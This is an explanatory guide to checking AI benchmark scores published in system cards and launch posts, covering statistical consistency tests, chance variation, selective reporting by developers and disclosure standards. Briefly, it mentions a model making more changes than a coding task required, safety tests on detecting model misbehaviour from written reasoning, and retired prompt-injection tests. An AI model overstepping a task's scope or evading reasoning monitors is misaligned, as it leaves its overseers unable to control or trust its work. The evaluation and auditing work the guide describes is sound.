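| Fable 5's best effort level on Vending-Bench, system card | Given | Given | Missing | Given | Missing |

The "old value" of the ExploitBench score is the 11.5% that OpenAI removed from the table, though it appears in the footnote as an alternative result rather than an earlier entry.

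A correction notice is more useful if it gives the old score as well as the new one, because other people will have copied the old one. Vellum's article, for instance, lists Astra's uncorrected score of 63.4 on HealthBench Professional, while the card lists 64.7. Without such a notice, a reader who sees both scores has to work out whether the two sources used different tests or one is out of date.

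For HealthBench Professional, a complete notice could look like this, assuming that the card's original score was 63.4. The cause and the check on other results are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published those details:

> September 22, 2026: We have changed GPT-6 Astra's score on HealthBench Professional from 63.4 to 64.7 because the first test used the wrong reasoning effort. We checked our other Astra results and found no other tests with this error. Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol increases from 2.9 to 4.2 points, and its ranking does not change.

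A correction notice can be written in four sentences without revealing trade secrets. If a developer can't fully describe the cause of an error, for example because that would reveal the questions in a private test, it can still name the kind of fault, such as a wrong setting or a grading error, and list the other results it has checked. It should also put the notice in every document that contains the old score, since someone who reads only the launch post won't see a correction in the system card.

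## How outside readers check whether two scores are consistent

Even when a developer gives no reason for a change, readers can often work out for themselves why two published scores differ. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save a dated copy of every document that contains one of the scores.
2. Note the model version, reasoning effort, harness, task set, number of attempts and grader behind each score.
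3. Check that each score is arithmetically possible.
4. Estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce.
5. Look for a run by someone other than the developer.
6. Classify the gap as explained, within chance, corrected or unexplained.

Most of these checks take only a browser and a calculator. Independent runs are the exception, because they depend on organisations with the money and access to test the model again.

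### Copies and conditions

Forlini traced the changes to Astra's scores through copies in an internet archive, but archives store pages at irregular intervals and may miss a version that was online for only an hour. Anyone who plans to quote a score should save their own copy and write down the date, time and page language.

Test conditions are often in footnotes. In a footnote to the Astra tables in its launch post, OpenAI explains that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT chats is "slightly different". The system card omits this, so the launch post is the better source on this point.

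According to another footnote, OpenAI gave Astra an extra message for the coding benchmark FrontierCode. The message, similar to one OpenAI uses in Codex, included advice such as avoiding unnecessary test files and unrelated clean-up. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the Claude models received the same advice. On the benchmark's extended set, Astra scored 64.5% and Claude Fable 5 scored 64.9%, and a difference that small could easily come from the message.

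Two scores for the same benchmark can also come from different sets of tasks. CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, has 40 applications, but OpenAI uses only 34, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI also reworked its hacking challenges between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI keeps the older and newer results separate.

If a condition is missing, it's safer to write "unknown" than to assume that the developer used its normal setting.

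### Is the score possible?

A benchmark with a fixed number of questions can produce only certain percentages. With ten questions, each either right or wrong, a model can score 70% or 80% but not 75%. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, used this fact to look for errors in psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and the test has three steps:

1. Multiply the reported score by the number of items.
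2. Round the result to the nearest whole number.
3. Divide that number by the number of items, round to as many decimals as the report uses, and compare.

Suppose a paper reports that 29.1% of 847 people agreed with a statement. That is about 246.5 people, but 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%, so no whole number of people gives 29.1%.

Brown and Heathers could apply the test to 71 articles from leading journals, and 36 of them contained at least one impossible average. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error. For percentages with one decimal, the test works with up to 1,000 items, and many AI benchmarks are within that limit. *GRIM*, from scrutiny, documents free software that runs the test.

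The FrontierMath scores in OpenAI's launch post are a good case for the test. Epoch AI lists 43 problems in the corrected Tier 4, but none of the scores that OpenAI has shown there fits 43:

| Published score | Nearest result out of 43 | Nearest result out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 42 (97.7%) | 40 (97.6%) |
| 87.8% | 38 (88.4%) | 36 (87.8%) |
| 83% | 36 (83.7%) | 34 (82.9%) |
| 80.5% | 35 (81.4%) | 33 (80.5%) |
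| 78% | 34 (79.1%) | 32 (78.0%) |
| 73.2% | 31 (72.1%) | 30 (73.2%) |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of problems beside the scores, so 41 is an inference, but it matches Epoch's usual practice of leaving out the two public problems. Averaging over several runs could also produce percentages that a single run can't, but with all 43 problems it would take at least 19 runs to get 97.6%.

The scores can't come from the uncorrected benchmark either. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a set of 50 problems, again including two public ones. On the other 48, the possible scores closest to 97.6% are 97.9% and 95.8%.

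One figure is still inconsistent. By September 5, OpenAI was listing Sol's score as 83.0%, but 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. Someone probably rounded the score to 83% and later added the zero to match the rest of the table. The error is harmless, but it suggests that not every figure in the table came straight from the test results.

A failed test can also show that the reader assumed the wrong scoring method. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so the score from a single run must be a multiple of 0.2%. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% isn't, probably because Anthropic averaged several runs.

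GPT-5.6 Sol's August score of 44.14% on ProtocolQA doesn't match a single attempt at each of 108 questions, because 47 correct answers would be 43.52% and 48 would be 44.44%. The score fits 143 correct answers out of 324, which could come from three attempts at each question. But it also fits 49 out of 111, so OpenAI may have used a slightly different number of questions.

The test doesn't work for scores with part marks, such as those on HealthBench, or for indexes that combine several benchmarks.

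Readers can also check a table by redoing its subtractions. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of AI tests, Miller (2024) lists invented scores of 83.6% and 87.7% with a difference of 3.1 points, but the difference is 4.1. A later table has 86.7%, which must be the number he meant instead of 87.7%.

Readers can also check a score against a published audit of the benchmark. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems it examined (59.4%). A model that solved all of the benchmark's other 418 problems and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6%. To reach 93.9%, Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of the 82. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post, makes this calculation and treats the result as a sign that the model had memorised some solutions. Anthropic says memorisation isn't a primary explanation for the model's gains. The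 calculation doesn't show whether the model memorised solutions, because it might also have guessed what a badly designed check expects.

### How much could be chance

The usual measure of chance variation is the standard error. For a test with *n* questions and a proportion *p* of correct answers, it is:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The standard error of the gap between two separate scores combines the two:

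SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

If two models are really equally good, chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty. A reader who checks twenty pairs of scores should therefore expect one such gap even if nothing is wrong.

On 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, o3 scored 75.7% in preview and 53% at release. The standard errors are 4.3 and 5.0 points, which combine to 6.6 if the two runs are treated as independent. The gap of 22.7 points is therefore about 3.4 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand times. If the released model had solved the seven tasks that ARC Prize marked wrong for lack of an answer, the gap would still be 2.4 standard errors. Better explanations than chance are that OpenAI had changed the model and that the released version used less computation.

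This calculation ignores that both models took the same tasks. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 programming problems, and one solves 160 and the other 150. Under the formula above, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points, so the five-point lead is only 1.2 standard errors.

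The uncertainty in a ten-problem lead depends on which problems each model solved. If the better model solved every problem the other did plus ten more, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.5 points and the lead is 3.2 standard errors. If it solved 40 that the other missed and missed 30 that the other solved, the paired standard error is 4.2 points. Different models usually miss some of the same questions, so a paired comparison can normally detect smaller differences than an unpaired one.

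A reader who knows only the correlation *r* between the two models' results can use another of Miller's formulas:

SE of the paired gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, the o3 gap would be nearly five standard errors instead of 3.4.

Cards usually leave out the result for each question, but on a test where models make very few mistakes, the totals can narrow down how many questions each model solved that the other missed. If there were 41 problems and one run per model, Astra missed one FrontierMath problem and Claude Fable 5.1 missed five. If Fable 5.1 also missed the problem that Astra missed, then Astra solved four problems that Fable 5.1 missed, and Fable 5.1 solved none that Astra missed. If Fable 5.1 solved that problem, then Astra solved five that Fable 5.1 missed, and Fable 5.1 solved one that Astra missed.

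If the models were equally good, each problem that only one of them solved would be like a coin toss. Four tosses would split four to none, in one direction or the other, 12.5% of the time, and six would split five to one or more unevenly 22% of the time, so Astra's lead of almost ten points could be luck. With the 78% that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1 on launch evening, the split would have been eight to none or nine to one, which chance produces about 1% or 2% of the time. OpenAI's temporary change to that score therefore made Astra's lead look larger and statistically convincing.

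### When the simple formula misleads

The standard error formula works badly on small tests and for scores near 0% or 100%. For Astra's 97.6% on 41 problems, the usual 95% range runs from 92.9% to 102.3%, though no score can exceed 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) argues against the formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions and recommends methods designed for small samples. The widely used Wilson interval runs from about 87% to 99.6% for Astra.

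Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* splits GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the old Tier 4 into two parts. The model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back. Readers can check these figures against the total score of 38% by converting them to counts. The model solved 7 and 11 problems, or 18 out of 48, which is 37.5% and rounds to 38%.

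By the simple formula, the gap between 25% and 55% is 2.2 standard errors, which would usually count as statistically significant. But Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of relying on an approximation, gives a p-value of about 7%, above the usual 5% cutoff. Epoch AI doesn't consider the difference statistically significant either. In any case, the model did worse on the problems that OpenAI had, so these results don't suggest that access to them helped.

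The formula also assumes that each question provides independent evidence. Some benchmarks contain related questions, such as one that repeats the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages. When Miller adjusted for this using results from Anthropic's models, the standard error almost doubled on that benchmark and tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. Five attempts at each of 41 problems give 205 answers, but the score is less precise than one from 205 different problems. Miller gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

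When the same model takes the same questions twice, the choice of questions can't cause a difference in scores, so the formula overstates the role of chance. For example, *How good is Mythos?* points out that Anthropic lists Mythos Preview's score on SWE-bench Pro as 77.8% in a table, while a chart in the model's system card implies 84.8%. On the 731 public questions, that gap is about 3.4 standard errors by the formula, and would be more with a paired comparison. Either the two scores were measured under different conditions or one of them is wrong. The post uses 77.8% because Anthropic repeats it in many other documents.

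All of these methods require the number of questions, which the Astra card does not give for the internal hallucination benchmark. The gap between Astra's two published rates, 4.2% and 2%, would be less than one standard error with 100 questions and about four standard errors with 2,000.

### Three successes in ten, then six in ten

The UK's AISI published two results for Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10.

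The conditions match as far as AISI describes them:

| Condition | April | May |
|---|---|---|
| Version | First checkpoint | Newer checkpoint |
| Task | The Last Ones, 32 steps | The same |
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Token budget | 100 million | Up to 100 million |
| Harness | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reasoning effort | Not specified | Not specified |

The newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten. If they were equally good, chance would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the scores alone don't show that the newer checkpoint is better. They also measure only how reliably each checkpoint completes one task, not how good it is at hacking in general.

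The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the first checkpoint never completed it. If the first checkpoint also had ten attempts and the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 21% of the time. Neither result is convincing alone, but both favour the newer checkpoint. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and describes the later version as much stronger. The improvement is probably real, but these runs don't show that the success rate doubled.

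The average number of completed steps would be more informative than the number of full successes, because it also counts partial progress. The first checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. AISI charts the newer checkpoint's progress on that task but gives no average for Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI had to leave that result out of its index.

Confusing the two checkpoints led to a public disagreement. *How good is Mythos?* uses AISI's first results and concludes that Mythos Preview was essentially tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking. Epoch AI mainly uses results for the version that Anthropic's partners received in April, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It points out that the first comparison wasn't necessarily wrong, because the early checkpoint was close to GPT-5.5.

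GPT-5.5's scores on The Last Ones also differ slightly. *How good is Mythos?* and OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 report two successes in ten attempts, while AISI's May post reports three. A difference of one success is too small to matter if AISI ran ten new attempts, but if the figures describe the same ten, someone counted differently or made a mistake.

### What outside evaluators can rerun

An independent run is the best check on a developer's score if the evaluator uses the same benchmark and describes the conditions. Epoch AI can do this for FrontierMath because it has the private problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* (2026) reports that Epoch measured 88% for Fable 5 on the corrected Tier 4, using Epoch's standard harness at maximum effort.

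OpenAI's Astra launch post lists Fable 5 at 87.8% in English and 90.2% in Filipino, which match 36 and 37 correct answers out of 41. Epoch's result of 88% supports the English figure, but it doesn't confirm the 87.8% for Fable 5.1, which is a different model.

The main outside evaluators can check different kinds of claim:

| Evaluator | What it can rerun | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | FrontierMath, including the private problems | Needs access to the model |
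| ARC Prize | The ARC-AGI benchmarks, including the semi-private tasks | Cost, and runs that fail to finish |
| Artificial Analysis | Its own index of several benchmarks | An index can't confirm a single score |
| METR | Its own long software tasks | Few tasks are long enough for the newest models |
| UK AISI | Its own hacking tasks and simulated networks | The newest models complete nearly all of the shorter tasks |

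Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published its own evaluation of Fable 5.1 on September 1, according to The Rundown's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs*. OpenAI's launch post for Astra includes the Artificial Analysis index, which lists scores of 61.2 for Astra and 65.7 for Fable 5.1. The index is useful evidence about overall ability, and it is less flattering to Astra than most of OpenAI's own comparisons, but it can't show whether Astra's score on a particular benchmark is correct.

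METR and AISI mostly use their own tasks, so they test the developer's broader claim rather than its reported score. If a developer reports a jump in hacking ability, AISI can check whether the model also improves on AISI's simulated networks. But Mythos Preview completed the six longest of AISI's shorter tasks every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, so a better model would get the same result on them.

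Cost limits who can repeat a test. ARC Prize publishes its harness and the models' answers to public tasks, so in principle anyone can repeat those runs. But one run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost ARC Prize between about $17,000 and $50,000, and ARC Prize relied partly on credits from OpenAI to test o3. A paid run may also fail to produce a valid score, as ARC Prize found with o3 at high effort.

Access can be just as hard to get. OpenAI let Epoch AI test GPT-5.4 before release, but GPT-5 Pro at first had no API, the interface that lets other software use a model, so Epoch's staff entered the problems in the web app and graded the answers by hand. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 6 of 48 problems in the web app, and 6 again when Epoch later used the API. It solved only four of the problems both times, so two identical scores can come from quite different results.

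Some models, such as the o3 preview and Mythos Preview, never reach general release, and a released model can become temporarily unavailable. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a directive from the US government and was working to restore it. During the suspension, outsiders couldn't repeat a test of either model.

Private tests are the hardest to check, because an outsider would need both the questions and the grading method. AISI announced in June that it was releasing parts of the software behind its evaluations. That helps others run tests in the same way, but they would still need the private tasks.

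When nobody can rerun a test, readers can sometimes find out whether its scores are comparable by asking the people who ran it. For its hacking index, Epoch AI had to take many scores from other organisations and read some of them off charts. The security company Irregular confirmed that its results for different developers' models were comparable. XBOW, another security company, had published results from an internal test, but Epoch couldn't confirm further details about them.

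### Classifying the gap

After these checks, a reader can put most gaps into one of four groups:

| Scores | Size of the gap | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1: 75.7% and 53% | 3.4 standard errors | Explained | Different model, less computation |
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones: 3 and 6 of 10 | p ≈ 0.37 | Within chance | Too few attempts |
| Astra on HealthBench Professional: 63.4 and 64.7 | 1.3 points | Corrected | OpenAI reported a "misconfiguration" |
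| Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Pro: 77.8% and 84.8% | 3.4 standard errors | Unexplained | No known difference in conditions |
| Astra's hallucination rate: 4.2% and 2% | Unknown | Unexplained | No number of items |

"Within chance" means only that the evidence is too weak to show a difference. The two Mythos Preview checkpoints are different models and may well differ in ability. If each had kept its success rate over 50 attempts, the results would have been convincing evidence of a difference.

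A gap counts as explained only if there is evidence that a proposed cause can produce a difference of that size. By that standard, the 6.5-point gap between the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional is still unexplained, although lower reasoning effort is a likely cause.

An unexplained gap between two scores isn't evidence of dishonesty. Brown and Heathers take a similar view of impossible averages. An inconsistency shows that someone made a mistake, but finding the true value requires the original data. If a document contains several inconsistencies, they think readers are entitled to ask what else in it might be wrong.

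## How outside readers look for selective reporting

All the checks so far start from scores that a developer has published. They can't reveal a test that it ran and left out, or nine weaker runs behind the one it reported. Selective reporting can take four forms:

- leaving out a benchmark on which the model did badly
- running a test several times, or trying several versions of a model, and publishing only the best result
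- choosing the rivals or settings that make the model look strongest
- leaving out details that readers need to judge a test, such as the number of questions

Readers can notice a missing detail in a single card, but they have to compare the card with the developer's earlier ones to find a missing benchmark.

### Benchmarks that left Anthropic's cards

Anthropic published cards for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, for Opus 4.8 on May 28 and for Opus 5 on July 24. The table lists the ability tests that Anthropic used in at least one earlier card but that have no section in the Opus 5 card. The scores come from the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 cards, except for some Mythos Preview scores, which come from *Section 6*, hugobowne's summary of that part of the card. A dash in the last column means Anthropic gives no reason for the omission in its summary of Opus 5's results.

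| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Reason or replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (images and text) | Left out | – | Contamination |
| MMMLU (knowledge in 14 languages) | 92.7% | – | Other multilingual tests |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 94.5% | 93.6% | – |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad | 97.6% | 96.7% | International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 82% (version 2.0) | 74.6% (version 2.1) | FrontierBench |
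| FrontierSWE (very long engineering tasks) | – | Ranked first | – |
| GraphWalks BFS (long texts) | 80.0% (up to 1 million tokens) | 85.9% (256,000 tokens) | ProgramBench |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 79.6% | 83.4% | OSWorld 2.0 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen), with tools | 92.8% | 87.9% | – |
| CharXiv Reasoning (charts), with tools | 93.2% | Reported | – |
| LAB-Bench FigQA (scientific figures), with tools | 89.0% | Reported | – |
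| ChartQAPro (charts), with tools | – | 72.3% | – |
| ChartMuseum (charts) | – | Reported | – |
| Finance Agent v2 | – | 53.9% | – |
| Vending-Bench 2 (running a business) | – | Reported | – |
| BioPipelineBench, LABBench2 and a structural biology test | – | Reported | – |

Comparing only the summary tables would have produced false alarms. SWE-bench Verified is missing from Opus 5's summary table, but Anthropic reports a score of 96.0% a page later. Anthropic also published other cards between May and July, and the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still included Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OSWorld-Verified, so those two tests disappeared later than the table suggests.

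Safety tests can disappear too, and those gaps may matter more. The Opus 4.8 card has a section with three kinds of test for whether an observer can detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. The Opus 5 card's table of contents has no heading on this subject. The results could be under another heading, so a reader should search the full text before concluding that Anthropic dropped them.

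### Do the reasons hold up?

The Mythos Preview card confirms that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro because of contamination. Anthropic found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mostly through textbooks and homework sites. Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were also in the training data as text, but Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions so that the answers changed while the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored 85.1% on the rewritten questions and 83.2% on the originals, according to *Section 6*, so memorised answers probably weren't helping much, and Anthropic kept CharXiv in the card. It couldn't write equivalent versions of enough MMMU-Pro questions to measure the effect on that benchmark.

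This explanation is fairly convincing. Contamination usually raises a score, so Anthropic probably gave up a good result by leaving the test out. However, Anthropic reported MMMU-Pro results in the February card for Opus 4.6, and those scores may be too high if the same images were already in the training data then.

Anthropic also has a good case for replacing Terminal-Bench and the US olympiad. It describes FrontierBench as a harder successor by the same team, and the International Mathematical Olympiad comes after national contests like the American one. The case for the long-text replacement is weaker, because readers lost a test without gaining a new one. ProgramBench, the only test under "Long context" in the Opus 5 card, was already in the Opus 4.8 card as a coding test.

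GPQA Diamond has no stated replacement. It had stopped separating the best models, since all four in the Mythos Preview table scored between 91.3% and 94.5%. With 198 questions, a score near 94% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Anthropic doesn't seem to have made a habit of hiding bad results on this test either, since in May it reported that Opus 4.8 scored 0.6 points below Opus 4.7.

A score missing from a system card may appear in another company's table. In the English version of its Astra launch post, OpenAI lists Opus 5 at 93.7% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as Opus 4.8's 93.6%. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic calls the model "substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 across the board". One flat result near the top of a test's range doesn't refute that claim, but the card omits the result.

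OpenAI has also retired tests. In the Astra card, it says it dropped two prompt-injection tests, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models had saturated them, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Readers can check this against the scores in the last card that included them. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood 96.23% of attacks in one of the replacement tests, so the replacements can still produce unfavorable results. However, a saturated test can still show whether a later model does worse, and readers can't find that out once the developer stops reporting the score.

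### A check on the whole pattern

Any single omission can have a good explanation, so it helps to check whether a developer drops its weak results more often than its strong ones. Anthropic's summary table for Opus 4.8 covers 16 benchmarks. On five of them, the model trailed either its predecessor or a rival. (This counts BrowseComp, where it was behind with one agent but ahead with several.)

| Opus 4.8's result in May | Kept for Opus 5 | Dropped or replaced |
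|---|---|---|
| Behind its predecessor or a rival | 2 | 3 |
| Ahead of every model listed | 7 | 4 |

Anthropic dropped or replaced three of the five weak results (60%) and four of the 11 strong ones (36%). This difference is weak evidence of selective reporting, because if Anthropic had chosen the seven at random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 60% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The same table for ten successive cards would be much better evidence. Anthropic also published new results that were unfavourable to Opus 5, including two in the summary table where GPT-5.6 Sol beats it, on ARC-AGI-2 and on the coding test DeepSWE.

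### Choosing rivals and settings

Developers choose which rivals to include. In the Opus 4.8 summary table, Anthropic compared its model with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in some rows it added Google's newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which beat Opus 4.8 on Finance Agent v2 by 57.9 to 53.9. Two months later, the summary table for Opus 5 included only one outside model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and no longer included Finance Agent, so readers couldn't tell from it whether Opus 5 had caught up with Google on financial work.

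The choice of settings can matter as much as the choice of rival. The Mythos Preview card contains enough figures to calculate three different leads over GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench:

| Comparison | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.4 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published score, from its own harness | 82% | 75.1% | 6.9 points |
| Anthropic's own test of GPT-5.4, standard limits | 82% | 68.3% | 13.7 points |
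| Corrected tasks and a four-hour limit | 92.1% | 75.3% | 16.8 points |

Anthropic put the smallest lead in its summary table and explained the larger ones in the text, but for FrontierBench it put the larger lead in the table. The Opus 5 summary table uses results from Harbor, an outside evaluation framework, in which Opus 5 led Sol by 43.3% to 34.4%. When Anthropic tested both models in one harness, the lead was two points smaller, at 44.4% to 37.5%. Using the outside results is defensible, and Anthropic published both pairs, so readers can see how much the choice affects the lead.

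Developers sometimes publish lower scores than they could have. On FrontierCode, Opus 5 lost points at high effort because it made more changes than the task required. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss, but it published the scores obtained without that instruction.

### The best of ten runs

Suppose a model's true score on a test is 70%, and each run has a standard error of three points. A single run has about a 93.3% chance of landing below 74.5%. Ten independent runs will all land below 74.5% only half the time:

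0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So if a developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the score will be at least 4.5 points too high in half of all cases. The average excess is about 4.6 points, and it grows slowly as the developer adds more runs:

| Independent runs | Average excess of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 27 | 6.0 points |
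| 100 | 7.5 points |

Two equally good models could therefore appear almost five points apart if one company published its only run and the other published the best of ten. The figures apply to independent runs of models with the same true score. If a developer tries ten versions whose true scores differ, the top scorer is probably better than average, and luck accounts for only part of its lead.

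Noise of three points is realistic for some tests. On its product page for Opus 5.5, Anthropic gives a standard error of 3.5 to 5 points for each model on Terminal-Bench-Science. Five trials of Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Multimodal ranged from 56.4% to 61.4%. Anthropic published the average, 59.0%, but publishing the best trial would have added 2.4 points.

Readers can look for the number of runs and for the word "averaged". If a card gives a single score without the number of runs, readers can't tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or its best. A developer that picks the best-scoring of several versions can still report an unbiased score by testing that version again and publishing only the new result, because the luck from the earlier runs doesn't carry over.

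### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

The best-known dispute about choosing among versions concerns Meta's Llama 4. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that the Maverick model ranked second in LMArena's public voting. But the version on LMArena was an experimental one that Meta had tuned for conversation. Meta mentioned this in its announcement, though not prominently. The version of Maverick that people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it to the leaderboard.

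LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. His denial doesn't settle the LMArena question, because a company can submit a specially tuned version without training on a test. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little and used different models for different benchmarks.

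Later in April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere, Stanford, MIT and other universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of LMArena, then also called Chatbot Arena. They found that a few companies could test several variants in private and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. In the abstract of the NeurIPS conference version, the researchers refer to Meta only as "one provider".

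If all 27 of Meta's variants had been equally good, the best score would have been about two standard errors too high on average. The variants presumably did differ, so that figure is only a guide to how much luck could add. A simpler explanation for the 30-place gap between the two Mavericks is that they were different models. A score can be accurate for the version voters saw and still mislead anyone who downloads the other one.

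Cohere had an interest in the outcome because it competes on the same leaderboard. According to a passage from the paper that Willison, a software developer, quotes on his blog, the inquiry began when the researchers submitted their own model, Aya Expanse. They noticed that LMArena was showing it to voters less often than proprietary models, and when they asked why in November 2024, they learned about the private testing.

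LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* said the site planned improvements. According to 404 Media, LMArena accepted some of the criticism but disputed several of the numbers and the description of how it ranks models. It had already announced after the Llama 4 dispute that it was updating its leaderboard policies. California's SB 53 would not have prevented the episode, since it doesn't require developers to disclose how many variants they tried on a leaderboard. Readers should still check that the name on a leaderboard exactly matches the model they can use.

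### Missing details

Readers can check a single card for missing details with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 criteria in six groups, and because some are alternatives, at most 23 apply to any one test. They include:

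- the number of questions and an example
- how the developer graded the answers
- the exact model version and the safeguards that were active
- the number of runs and the margin of error
- how well people do on the same test
- what result would have changed the developer's conclusion

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. This table has the best-documented test in each report:

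| Report | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, so each company could have improved its report by copying the others. None met the remaining seven, which include giving an example question and stating what would have proved the conclusion wrong.

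Some of the missing details would have changed how worrying a result looked. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, in an easier format where the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point increase in a dangerous ability that readers of OpenAI's report would have missed. OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for not using the recommended format, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report.

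The reports in this study are now more than a year old, and disclosure has improved in places. In the cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic says that unless it specifies otherwise, every result comes from the final version of the model with safeguards on. That statement covers two of the STREAM criteria for most of each card.

Gaps are still common across the industry. *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, from Evaluation Cards, a project that collects published scores, finds that 78% of results omit at least one relevant setting. The most common omissions are the limit on output length and the settings that control how the model picks each word. OpenAI omitted something more basic, the number of questions in Astra's hallucination test.

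Sometimes a developer describes a test but withholds the result. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi complained that Google did this repeatedly for Gemini 3 Pro and that Anthropic did it several times in a 150-page card.

*Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) gathered 22 model and system cards, with about 476,000 words in total. It found that two releases can both include long benchmark tables but share few results that readers can compare directly, because companies choose different tests or run the same ones under different conditions. New benchmarks make this worse in the short term. A harder test separates the best models again, but it has no scores for older models unless someone tests them on it.

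The group Free Systems condensed AI system cards into trading cards for 28 models from nine developers. The trading cards make differences in reporting easier to see, but they can also repeat a developer's choice of scores. *Model Cards* lists Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9 on ARC-AGI-3, and a reader who relied on that figure could easily miss the 62.7% from the Standard harness.

### Why a gap doesn't prove intent

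Evaluation Cards treats an undisclosed detail as "a claim deliberately not made (not an error)". This rule is useful for scoring documents because developers get no credit for information they haven't provided. But it goes too far as a description of motives, since someone may have forgotten to include a setting or not known that readers would need it.

Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. *Issue Brief*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents large AI developers, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests. Main findings and public benchmark results would be open to everyone, detailed methods would go to a trusted network, and private datasets and specific weaknesses would stay with the developer. The Forum's members benefit from a rule that lets them publish less, but a full description of a weapons test could help someone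 build a weapon. As a compromise, STREAM lets a developer that withholds a detail for security reasons still get credit if an outside party confirms that the information exists.

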